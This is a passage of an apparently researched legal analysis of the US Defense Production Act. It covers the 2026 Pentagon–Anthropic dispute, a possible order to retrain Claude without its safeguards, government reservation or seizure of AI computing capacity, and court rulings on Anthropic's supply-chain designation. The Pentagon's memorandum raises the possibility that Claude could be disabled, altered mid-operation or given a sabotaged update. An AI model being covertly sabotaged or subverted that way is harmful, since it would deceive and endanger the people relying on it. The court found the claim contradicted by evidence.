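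An order to change one company's contract does not fit this scheme well, because the military already had Claude but lacked permission to use it in two ways. The government could reply that it had too few models for classified work, since Claude was the only one. It could also point out that a "directive", one of the three types of allocation order, can require a company "to take or refrain from taking certain actions". If those arguments seemed too weak, Commerce could amend its rules, which normally means publishing a draft for comment. President Trump could also have issued an order himself. Baker notes that a president's own direction takes precedence over an agency's, and a court would then have had to decide mainly on the words of the Act.

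Anthropic's moral objection would have carried little weight by itself. Title I's exception for weapons work covers only chemical and biological weapons, so a government lawyer would argue that Congress considered unwilling suppliers and chose not to protect those who object to other weapons.

Bullock, whom Rozenshtein quotes, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, was more confident. He told Grantham-Philips that he expected the government to lose because its demand seemed "very out of bounds under the text of the law". Dodge also says, with good support, that no president had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. His argument from the text is weaker. The allocations clause alone probably favors the government slightly, though when read with the regulations in force that February, it probably favored Anthropic.

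### A model retrained to remove its safeguards

Anthropic would have had to train Claude further to remove the built-in safeguards that made it refuse certain requests. The government would probably have relied on compelled contracting, since it would be ordering new work.

The government's best textual argument comes from the Act's definition of "services", which in the US Code (2021) includes the "development" of a critical technology item. Retraining a model looks like development, and officials could easily call Claude a critical technology. Rozenshtein sets out this argument but doubts that it would persuade a court. The definition helps the government show that retraining is a service, but not that it can order a company to start providing one. "Allocating" services usually means deciding who gets those that already exist.

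Baker had examined that problem five years earlier and found section 101 ambiguous on whether the government may make a company accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily make. The reference to "performance under contracts" suggests contracts that already exist, while the power to "require acceptance" suggests new ones. He added that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security appeared on their websites to take the broad view that the government may do so. Baker concluded that if Congress wants companies to accept such contracts, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

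During the pandemic, General Motors and Ford produced ventilators, which they did not ordinarily make, by working with medical companies that already made them. Officials and companies seem to have dealt with the problems this raised case by case. The carmakers' experience shows that a company can make something new under the Act, but it is weak evidence that the government can force an unwilling company to do so.

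Under the regulations, Anthropic could have refused on the ground that the order was for "a service not performed". But Amodei's own statement says that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to provide custom models for national security customers. The government could argue that Anthropic already adapted models for the military and was only being asked for another version. Anthropic would answer that tailoring a model is different from removing its safeguards. The result might depend on how broadly a judge described the "service".

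A defense consultant suggested a different argument to Axios, that the Act speeds up production of commercially available goods, whereas the military's Claude was custom-built software. This argument seems weak because the Pentagon places rated orders for missiles and radar, which are not ordinary commercial goods either.

The government would also have had a practical problem, because Title I does not cover employment contracts. If enough of the relevant staff had resigned, Anthropic might have been unable to deliver.

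Liability would also have worried the company, which had publicly called its model too unreliable to fire weapons. Baker reads section 707 as protecting suppliers from claims for broken contracts but not from tort claims, such as lawsuits over injuries. His reading is open to dispute, because the section bars "damages or penalties" in general terms, but the company would not have wanted to test it in court.

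Retraining is harder for the government to justify than a change in contract terms, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The definition of services gives the government an argument, but on balance the Act's text and the refusal rule favor Anthropic.

### The major questions doctrine, free speech and the Apple dispute

Anthropic could also have invoked the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court had recently used to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Because an order to one company would cost the economy far less than those tariffs did, Anthropic would have had to stress how much power the government was claiming. If a president can use a defense contract to rewrite a software company's terms or redesign its product, he could do the same to many other suppliers. Dodge called this prospect "a Pandora's box".

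The government had a good reply because, as Rozenshtein points out, Congress wrote the Act to let presidents direct the economy and clearly authorized some compulsion. The doctrine would therefore have done little to block priority access. It would have helped Anthropic more against an order to change its terms, and most against an order to retrain Claude, where the government's reading of the Act was least certain.

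Forced retraining would also have raised a First Amendment question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that the Constitution protects some of the choices companies make when they use algorithms to select and arrange content, though several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Anthropic could argue that it makes similar editorial choices when it decides how Claude should respond, and that an order to remove Claude's safeguards would force the company to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled.

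The military setting would have made this argument harder to make, because a version of Claude on a classified network is used only by government personnel, who would know why it behaved differently from the public version. Anthropic could reply that the government may not make people write something they object to, even if few people will read it. The argument is also much weaker against a demand to drop the contractual limits, because they restrict what the customer does and don't change Claude's answers. Anthropic's later court victory does not settle these questions, because the judge found that the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism, which is a different kind of First Amendment violation.

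The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. Like a retraining order, this would have required a company's engineers to defeat a safeguard they had built. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, saying it wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

In the Apple litigation, the FBI relied on a weaker statute, the All Writs Act, which lets courts fill procedural gaps but does not itself authorize the government to compel production. The Defense Production Act does, so the New York judge's reasoning would not apply directly. Rozenshtein still finds the comparison useful, because even under a stronger law a judge might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product. Baker, writing before the Anthropic dispute, saw the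 Apple litigation as both a possible model for future Defense Production Act cases and a warning against them.

### How Anthropic could have gone to court

Hegseth's Friday deadline did not come from the Act. A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order, which is more urgent. If the Pentagon had sent Anthropic a DX order on 27 February, the company would have had until 13 March to answer. Shorter limits, some as short as six hours, apply only to emergency preparedness orders for a hazard that has occurred or is imminent.

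Anthropic could have used that time to reject the order and give its reasons, but if a court later found the order valid, prosecutors could have charged the company or its executives with willful refusal. The government could also have asked a judge to enforce the order at once.

Bullock thought Anthropic would more likely comply under protest and immediately ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that stops the government from acting until the judge can hold a full hearing. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. Complying under protest avoids the criminal risk and still lets the company dispute the legality of the government's order.

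To get a restraining order, Anthropic would have had to show that it was likely to win and that it would otherwise suffer harm a court could not repair later. It could have made a reasonable case for such harm, since money would not undo past surveillance or a past strike. If the government had ordered retraining, the company might have had slightly more time, because the work would take a while. The government would have argued that judges should not interfere with the military's choice of tools, and some judges would have been receptive. The outcome would probably have depended on which of the three demands the written order made, which is one reason a vague threat suited the Pentagon while it stayed out of court.

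### A threat without an order

Baker observed that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". He was describing the Biden administration's friendly talks with vaccine makers. Rozenshtein applied the point to Hegseth, arguing that he did not need a winning legal argument if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior.

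A company in that position has to weigh an expensive lawsuit, a possible criminal case and the loss of a major customer against two clauses in a contract. Competitors may also take its place. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work. Dodge thought the administration was counting on such pressures to make Anthropic "just give in on Friday".

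Anthropic later told a court that the purpose had been intimidation. In its complaint, which PPC Land quotes, the company says Pentagon officials confirmed to the press that the meeting "was not intended to drive resolution". This is one party's account in a lawsuit, but it fits with the fact that a four-day deadline was set even though the memorandum had allowed more than four months to change the contracts.

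The threat did not work on Anthropic. The company, whose value Bloomberg Law put at $380 billion, could afford a long legal fight, and it had some leverage because the Pentagon needed Claude. A small supplier that depended on military contracts might have given in, perhaps without the public ever hearing about it.

The reason Hegseth dropped the threat is less clear. An order would have kept the military dependent on a company that he had accused of trying to dictate terms, and Anthropic would almost certainly have challenged it. Designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was an easier way to punish the company because it required nothing from Anthropic, but the military lost the model it had been trying so hard to keep.

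### The expiry date

In February the Act was in force under the stopgap extension due to end on 30 September, but there is no sign that this affected either side's conduct. Amodei did not mention it in his statement, and Axios' account of the meeting does not suggest that Hegseth did.

The Act's expiry date gave neither Hegseth nor Anthropic much reason to act differently. Hegseth had 215 days between his Friday deadline and the expiry, and the new contract language was due twelve weeks before the expiry. Anthropic could not have waited that long to answer an order, and the expiry would not have freed it from a contract it had already accepted or from prosecution for an earlier refusal.

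Hegseth took a political risk. Congress would have to vote on the Act again within months, and Grantham-Philips noted that lawmakers might have Anthropic in mind when they did. Hegseth still threatened to use the Act in a way that Dodge called "without precedent". If renewal votes restrain administrations in advance, this was a good occasion for one to do so.

The Act's expiry would have mattered more if the dispute had lasted longer. The Pentagon wanted each new model within 30 days of its release, and a contract for the February 2026 version of Claude would soon have covered an outdated product. Unless that contract also covered later models, the Pentagon would have needed a new order for each one, and after 30 September it could have issued those orders only if Congress had renewed the Act.

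## Whether the government could seize computing capacity

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a model, but to train or run AI on a large scale, a government would also need chips, data centers and electricity. Private companies own most of the advanced chips. Until 1953 the Act let the president take such property outright. It no longer does, though its allocations power might let the government reserve a large share of a company's machines for months. Two other laws, which have no expiry date, still let a president seize factories.

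### What the original Title II allowed

Levin notes that Congress modeled many of the Act's provisions on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The government had recently requisitioned private property during World War II, and section 201 of the original *Defense Production Act of 1950* let the president "requisition such property or the use thereof". The property could be equipment, supplies or component parts, or the materials and facilities needed to make, service or operate them. An AI chip would probably have counted as equipment or a component, and a data center as a facility needed to operate it. Because the power covered the "use" of property, the government could use a machine without buying it.

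The president first had to determine that:

- the national defense needed the property;
- the need was immediate, and allowed neither delay nor resort to another source;
- the government had exhausted all other means of getting the property on fair and reasonable terms.

The last condition meant that officials had to try to buy or rent before they took anything.

The president then set the compensation, based on the property's value when the government took it. An owner who thought the amount was too low received 75 percent of it promptly and had three years to sue for more. Once the government no longer needed a building or land, the former owner could buy it back at fair value, and three appraisers settled any dispute over the price. Owners of equipment had a similar chance where practical, except for interchangeable goods and items worth less than $1,000.

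Congress tightened the rules for taking land and buildings, apparently in the 1951 renewal. By 1952 the Act let the president take them only through condemnation, a court process in which the government acquires property and pays for it. The requisition power ended on 30 June 1953. Its text remained in the law until Congress repealed it on 30 September 2009, according to the U.S. Code.

### The steel seizure case

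President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 without using Title II, which was still in force. The steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for the next morning, and Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea. He told the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government, but the companies obeyed under protest and sued.

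A district judge ruled against the government on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended the ruling the same day, so the government kept the mills. On 2 June the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the companies in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. It had called the Defense Production Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The Court also held that Truman could not rely on his role as commander in chief. Black wrote that taking private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers".

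Lawyers now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had neither granted nor denied the power, and weakest when the action conflicted with what Congress wanted. He put the steel seizure in the weakest group because Congress had passed laws on how to seize private property and Truman had ignored them.

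A president's lawyer might now argue that the end of Title II helps the government, because it leaves one less procedure for a president to follow. Justice Tom Clark, one of the six justices who ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, thought a president had to follow any procedure that Congress had laid down for a crisis. Where there was none, he wrote, the president's power "depends upon the gravity of the situation confronting the nation".

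This argument is weak for a data center. Congress let the seizure power end and later repealed its text, which looks more like a refusal than silence, and it has left other seizure laws in place. The dissent also provides little support, because Chief Justice Fred Vinson stressed that the nation's entire basic steel production had been about to stop and said the case did not involve the seizure of "even a single industrial plant". A president who took over one cloud provider without a statute would probably lose in court, unless an attack was under way or imminent, a situation Justice Harold Burton expressly left open.

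*Youngstown* helps a company much less when the president acts under a power that Congress has granted. Jackson thought courts should give such a seizure "the widest latitude of judicial interpretation". Whether the government could seize computing capacity therefore depends mostly on how far the surviving powers in Title I extend.

### Three ways to get computing without owning it

A rated order for cloud computing has the strongest legal basis. It needs only the usual written determination, priority rating and delivery date. If the provider has enough idle chips to meet that date, no other customer loses anything.

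Priority for hardware would help the government or its contractors build new capacity. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example of how a priority rating passes down the supply chain, a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must put the same rating on its order for the semiconductors inside. Likewise, a contractor building computers for the military could move ahead of commercial buyers waiting for AI chips. Electrical equipment may take an extra step, since the regulations have a separate procedure for requesting authority to rate orders for production and construction equipment.

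Ratings do not increase the supply of chips or bind foreign factories. This is a serious limit because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips. A rated order could put the Pentagon first in line at Nvidia, an American designer of these chips, but it could not make Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer produce more. It also would not take chips from a company that already has them.

An allocation order could take computing capacity from existing customers. The type that best suits a data center is a "set-aside", which requires a company to reserve materials, services or facilities "in anticipation of the receipt of rated orders". The provider would have to keep machines available before the military sent it any particular job.

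The conditions for reserving capacity are much stricter than those for a rated order. They date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), which carried out an instruction from Congress in the 2009 renewal. Commerce must show that priority orders are not enough and write a plan that gives the percentage or quantity of capacity it wants, the companies affected, the start and end dates, and how the reservation fits with the companies' existing orders. The plan must also include any steps to reduce disruption for civilian buyers.

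### Chips, cloud time and model weights

Title I's allocations power covers "materials, services, and facilities". Most of what a data center contains fits at least one of these categories.

| Resource | Likely category | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Materials, which include "products" and "components" | An order that controls the civilian market may need a scarcity finding |
| Rented computing time | Services | Congress added "services" to the allocations power only in 1991 |
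| A data center | Facilities | Little doubt about the building itself |
| Model weights | Unclear; perhaps a "product" or "technical information" | The definition covers only information "ancillary" to the use of another item |

The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* defines facilities to include "services relating to the use" of a building, so a government lawyer could describe rented computing time as part of a facility as well as a service. The government could fall back on the facility argument if a court read the 1991 change narrowly.

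Commerce's wording of the order could determine whether the president has to approve it. The scarcity test in section 101(b) protects the civilian market only when the government controls the general distribution of a "material". An order reserving a large part of the nation's AI chips might trigger the test, but reserving the same capacity as computing time arguably would not, even though customers would lose just as much. A judge might see that wording as evasion, but that part of the Act does not mention "services".

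Model weights are a poor fit for allocation even if they count as a product, because allocation normally means dividing up a limited supply. A company can copy its weights for the government at almost no cost, and nobody has to go without. An order to hand them over would amount to a forced transfer of a trade secret. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property, so the developer would have a claim for payment. The developer's loss might be enormous if the copy leaked.

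### A hypothetical: 30 percent of a provider's AI chips for 90 days

Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 AI chips in the United States. Customers under contract are using 90,000 of them, and 10,000 are idle. The Commerce Department orders the provider to reserve 30,000 chips for a military cyberdefense program for 90 days. The provider normally charges $2 an hour for each chip.

The reservation covers 64.8 million chip-hours, worth $129.6 million at the ordinary price. A third of the chips it requires are idle, but the provider must take the other 20,000 from customers.

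#### The findings

The secretary of defense could easily make the written determination for a military cyberdefense program. The Commerce Department would then have to show that rated orders could not meet the need or would cause too much economic disruption.

That second step is difficult for the government. If the Pentagon knows what it wants to run, it can already send the provider a rated order, which the provider must put ahead of other customers' work. Commerce would need to explain why that was not enough. It might say that the program cannot predict its workload, as when it has to respond to an attack within minutes, or that a sudden series of rated orders would disrupt customers more than one reservation announced in advance. Either reason could be true, but Commerce would need evidence.

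The order probably would not need the president's approval under the scarcity test, because one provider's chips are not the general civilian market. If Commerce imposed the same 30 percent reservation on every large provider, the argument for applying the test would be much stronger.

#### The burden on one company

Choosing a single provider could also conflict with the Code of Federal Regulations, which requires Commerce to distribute allocation orders "equitably among the suppliers" and bars it from making anyone give up "a disproportionate share of the civilian market". The provider's competitors would keep all their chips and could sign up the customers it had to turn away. Some of those customers would not come back after 90 days.

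If large providers had a million suitable chips between them, Commerce could get the same 30,000 by reserving 3 percent from each. It might still justify ordering them all from one provider if only that provider had the right security clearances or chips. Without such a reason, the hypothetical order looks unlawful under Commerce's own rules, even if the Act allows it. Commerce could amend the rules, but that would take time.

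#### Displaced customers

The order would have to state how the reservation ranks against the provider's existing DX, DO and unrated orders. It might therefore displace ordinary commercial customers but not other rated work. The regulations do not allow Commerce to ration services "at the retail level", so it would be safer for the government to set the total amount of capacity reserved and let the provider choose which large customers to cut.

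A customer training a model could usually save its progress and resume later, though three months is a long delay in the AI industry. A customer running a public product on the chips would be worse off, since its users might leave within days. The liability shield in section 707 would stop both customers from recovering damages from the provider.

AI companies with long-term cloud contracts probably could not recover from the government either if it seized the capacity they had contracted for. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company lost a valuable contract to buy steel after the government requisitioned the mill's entire output of steel plate during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, and owed the buyer nothing.

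#### Payment

The Pentagon would pay the ordinary price for computing that it ordered from the reserve. The allocation rules don't cover payment for reserved chips that it leaves idle. If the program used only half of them, the provider would receive $64.8 million and lose the chance to sell time on the other half to other customers.

The owner would have fared better on this point under Title II. If the president had valued the 90 days' use at the ordinary price, an owner who disputed that valuation would have promptly received about $97 million and could have sued for more. Under the allocation order, the provider would have to sue to get anything for the idle time.

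The owner's claim would rest on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public use but requires it to pay "just compensation". Owners normally seek payment in the Court of Federal Claims, often years later. The taking does not have to be permanent. Justice William Douglas, who voted against Truman in *Youngstown*, and Vinson, who voted for him, both thought the government had to pay for temporary possession.

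The most useful precedent for the provider is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop, 30 percent in one of the two years at issue, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking. A government lawyer would point out that the growers lost their raisins for good, while the provider keeps its chips and regains full use of them after 90 days. But unsold chip time is also lost for good, and AI chips lose value quickly. The provider would have a good claim for the idle time but a weak one for time the Pentagon had used and paid for.

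#### Review in court

The provider would have to comply while it challenged the order. If it could not comply fully, it would have to tell Commerce at once, explain why and do as much as it could. It could ask Commerce for an exception and appeal a refusal, but the 90 days might run out first.

The provider could also ask a federal judge for an injunction. The steel companies in *Youngstown* won one 22 days after the seizure, but it had no immediate effect. The Supreme Court ruled in their favor on day 55. At the same speed, the reservation would have 35 days left when the provider won in the Supreme Court. The Court was willing to decide *Youngstown* early because the damage was hard to measure and because earlier cases made it doubtful that owners could recover money for an unlawful taking.

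To get an injunction, the provider would argue that Commerce had no authority to issue the order and that money would not repair the damage. But it would have a better claim for compensation if Commerce did have authority, because the government clearly has to pay for a lawful taking. The government would probably tell the judge considering the injunction that the provider could sue for money later.

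#### The expiry date

If Commerce issued the order on 5 December 2026, the 90 days would run until 5 March 2027, and 84 of them would fall after 11 December. If Congress did not renew the Act, the savings clause probably would not preserve the reservation, just as it probably would not preserve Commerce's order on critical materials. The sunset clause would therefore limit the Pentagon, which could secure computing time beyond 11 December by signing contracts but probably not by ordering a company to hold chips for later.

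### Whether a reservation is a seizure

A provider could argue from the Act itself that the order amounts to seizure. In 1950 Congress gave the president one power to allocate materials and facilities and a separate power to requisition property "or the use thereof". Taking control of a provider's machines for 90 days is taking their use. Congress allowed requisitioning only in an emergency, after officials had tried to reach fair terms, and with prompt payment. It let that power end in 1953. If "allocate" now covers the same thing, the government has regained the requisition power without those conditions.

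The provider could also argue that an order can be a seizure even if the provider stays in the data center. Truman's order left the steel companies' managers in place, let the companies pay dividends and kept their existing contracts in force. It was still called a seizure, because the companies could no longer decide what to do with their mills. A provider that must keep 30,000 chips free for the military similarly cannot decide what to do with those chips.

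The government's reply also begins with the 1950 text. Congress put the power to "allocate materials and facilities" in Title I and the power to requisition in Title II, so it must have meant the two powers to do different things. Allocating a facility must include some control over who uses it, or the word "facilities" would have no effect. In 1953 Congress ended the requisition power and kept the allocation power. In 2009 it repealed the rest of Title II and, in the same law, told agencies to write rules for allocating facilities. It would be strange to do both if reserving capacity in a facility were a form of requisition.

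The set-aside also differs from Truman's order in practice. Under the set-aside, the provider's staff run the machines, the provider charges its normal price, and the order ends on a known date. The government does not own the chips, enter the building or set anyone's wages. Truman's order had no end date and let Sawyer set the steelworkers' terms of employment.

A short set-aside that Commerce spread fairly among providers would probably be a lawful allocation, though the government might still owe compensation for reserved computing time it did not use. The argument that the order is a seizure becomes stronger if the government takes a larger share of capacity, extends the end date or has officials operate the machines themselves. An order for all of a provider's chips with no end date would be very hard to distinguish from the seizures that Title II allowed.

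Courts have had little reason to draw that line because allocation orders have been rare. Baker found almost none since the Korean War, but seems to have overlooked FEMA's April 2020 order, which kept certain masks and gloves from leaving the country. Commerce issued another, on critical materials, in August 2026. Both orders concerned exports of goods, and neither made a company reserve part of its capacity, so a judge reviewing the 30 percent order would have almost no modern practice to go by. The government could argue that Congress kept the power for exactly this kind of rare emergency, while the provider could argue that officials went more than 70 years without thinking they could do this in ordinary times.

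### Seizure laws outside the Act

Two other statutes expressly allow the government to take over a plant. One is section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which Jackson and Clark both cited as a procedure Truman could have tried. The other is an industrial mobilization law in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the title on the armed forces.

| | Title II of the Act, 1950 text | Selective Service Act, section 18 | Title 10, section 4882 |
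|---|---|---|---|
| When the government can take property | Immediate need, with other means exhausted | A supplier refuses or fails to fill an order | War or imminent war, and a supplier refuses an order |
| What it can take | Equipment, supplies, materials, facilities | A plant, mine or other facility | A plant that can make arms or necessary supplies |
| Payment | Just compensation | Fair and just rental | Fair and just rental |
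| Expiry | Ended in 1953 | None | None |

Under section 18, the president can order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. The supplier must give the order the precedence the president sets. If it refuses or fails to do so, the president can take immediate possession of its plant and have a government agency run it. The text in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, certified in April 2026, has no expiry date. Congress ended new draft calls in 1973, but that cutoff applies only to inducting people.

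Section 18 has a check that Title I lacks. For an order above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous session, during which either house can block the order by passing a resolution of disapproval. The 30 percent reservation would be five times that amount. The one-house veto is probably invalid, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar one in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), but the notice and waiting requirements may well survive. The delay would be a serious problem for a president who needed computing capacity within weeks.

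Section 18 also covers only "articles or materials." These include AI chips, so the president could order chips from an American manufacturer and seize its factory if it refused. But cloud computing is a service, and section 18 does not mention services. The government might try to avoid this limit by ordering a trained model as an "article" and treating the data center as the facility that produces it. That reading seems strained for a law written in 1948, though no more so than some of the arguments about Title I.

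Another part of section 18 closely resembles the hypothetical. It lets the president require all steel producers to reserve "such percentages of the steel production" as military contractors need, with each producer reserving the same share, and seize the plants of any that refuse. According to a note in the U.S. Code, until 1990 the president had to report to Congress when the share exceeded 10 percent. A cloud provider could argue that when Congress wants to let the government reserve a percentage of an industry's output, it says so expressly, as it did for steel but not for computing. The argument would help the provider but not settle the question, because the Defense Production Act was passed two years later and uses much broader language.

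Section 4882 of the U.S. Code's *Armed Forces* title applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". Any department can then order necessary products or materials from a company that makes them or could make them. If the company refuses to prioritize the order, to make what the government wants or to charge a reasonable price, the president can take over a plant equipped to make arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". The law does not say who decides that war is imminent, and courts would probably be slow to second-guess a president on that point, which weakens this limit.

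The section has no end date either, and the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* text was unchanged in July 2026. It also fits a chip factory better than a data center, because it covers plants for "manufacturing". Under both laws, the company can avoid seizure by filling the order. Anyone who willfully refuses risks up to three years in prison, compared with a maximum of one year under Title I.

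The government also has a general power to condemn property, which Jackson counted among the procedures open to Truman. It could use this power to acquire a data center, or the temporary use of one, if Congress had authorized the purpose and provided the money. Condemnation is slow, however, and the machines may be out of date within a few years.

Congress has set no end date on the harshest powers over industrial property, so they do not depend on renewal votes. If the Defense Production Act lapsed on 11 December, the president would lose the milder power to reserve cloud capacity but could still seize a chip factory whose owner had refused an order.

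### The debate over nationalizing AI

Calls to nationalize AI companies became more common in 2026, but their best-known supporters seem to be arguing for a new policy, not relying on the Act. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that its owners cannot be trusted with it.

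The Act would do little to help Sanders, who wants the public to own shares, because Title I deals with contracts, materials, services and facilities. Even the original Title II covered a company's equipment and buildings, not its stock. A president could have used it to seize all of an AI developer's chips, but not to take ownership of the company.

Opponents' objections go beyond legal authority. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and a "soft" kind that works through equity stakes or profit sharing, mainly because he thinks officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches succeed. He also cites reports that senior Trump administration officials had held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic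 about taking shares or part of their profits.

The soft kind is already common in other industries. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the administration has acquired a stake, beginning with 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Much of the $8.9 billion for Intel came from grants the government had already promised under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. She sees the stakes as bids for control, unlike earlier bailouts meant to rescue failing companies.

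Some of these deals use money from Title III of the Defense Production Act, including the delayed purchase of a stake in Trilogy Metals. The government might use the same money to invest in an AI or data center company, if the president could make the required findings and the company agreed to sell a stake. If the act lapsed, that money would be unavailable for new deals, but the government has other sources, as the Intel purchase showed.

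## Powers over AI companies that do not expire with the Act

A renewal vote restrains a president only if he can't get the same result under another law. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls and two supply-chain security laws against Anthropic, none of which depends on Congress renewing the Defense Production Act. The Act's power to form voluntary agreements is also permanent, but it works only on companies that want to take part.

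### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Competitors that agree on what to produce, or when to sell it, risk prosecution and lawsuits under the antitrust laws. Section 708 gives them a defense if they act under an agreement with a government sponsor. The U.S. Code sets out the steps:

1. The president finds that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
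2. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, consults the companies. The official first needs the approval of the attorney general, who consults the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the other federal antitrust enforcer.
3. The sponsoring official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends Congress a copy.
4. The attorney general finds in writing that the government could not reasonably achieve its purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement, or with none.

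An agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it. Antitrust officials monitor it. A company can use the agreement as a defense in an antitrust case, but it must prove that it kept to the agreement and followed the rules. The defense fails if the company acted in order to break the antitrust laws.

President Trump made the required finding for munitions on 11 June 2026, citing "limited production capacity, fragile supply chains" and other bottlenecks, and delegated the authority to Defense Secretary Hegseth, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for industrial base policy, had been pushing the idea for nine months. He wanted to describe supply problems to the companies and let them "communicate and work together, essentially collude",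 as Roque (2026) reported in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*. "Collude" was an exaggeration, since collusion is normally secret and the attorney general has to approve these talks.

AI developers could probably use section 708 to coordinate some safety measures. The June finding covers only munitions, so the president would need to make another. That should not be difficult, because the conditions he identifies only have to be ones that "may" pose a threat. He could cite the theft of model weights by a foreign military, or AI-assisted attacks on power grids. Developers could then warn each other about attacks on their systems, adopt common tests for dangerous abilities, or agree to hold back any model that failed those tests.

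The attorney general's finding would be the harder step. An agreement to delay releases reduces competition a great deal, while sharing warnings about attacks barely does. The attorney general would have to explain why common tests without a delay were not enough. The agreement might also achieve little if a leading developer stayed out, because section 708 does not give the government power to make anyone join.

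### The supply-chain designation of Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, a little over an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and barring military contractors from doing any business with it. He expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period. The government cannot use a law for excluding suppliers to force one to keep working, so it might have had to return to the Defense Production Act to carry out that threat.

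Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for weapons or intelligence work. Section 4713 of Title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agency heads a similar power over a wider range of information technology. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) says the only publicly reported use of such powers before the Anthropic designation was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

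Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He described the company's contract terms as an "operational veto" and complained that Anthropic had become increasingly hostile in the press.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes evidence that contradicts the first argument. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. It cannot see what the military asks Claude, and it has no technical means of enforcing its two contractual limits. Government lawyers later stopped relying on remote interference and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update. But the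 Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before they use it, and the government did not explain why those tests would miss the sabotage.

The Pentagon had a reasonable concern about relying on a supplier that restricts how the military may use its product. Endrias and Rozenshtein accept this, although they think the designation was unlawful. The ordinary remedy is to buy from another supplier, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon was free to do so.

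#### The California ruling

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in federal court in California. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August.

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it. Lin held that this definition covers covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond beforehand.

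Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act made it harder to believe that the Pentagon feared sabotage. Lin wrote that using the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a threat to it. She also cited an email that Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, in which he said the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

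The Pentagon had also skipped some required steps. Its own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it. Hegseth also had to decide whether a less intrusive measure would work and explain his reasoning to congressional committees. He sent six identical letters saying that no such measure was available, without discussing any alternatives.

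The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. That ban could have done the most damage, because Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which are both Pentagon contractors.

#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

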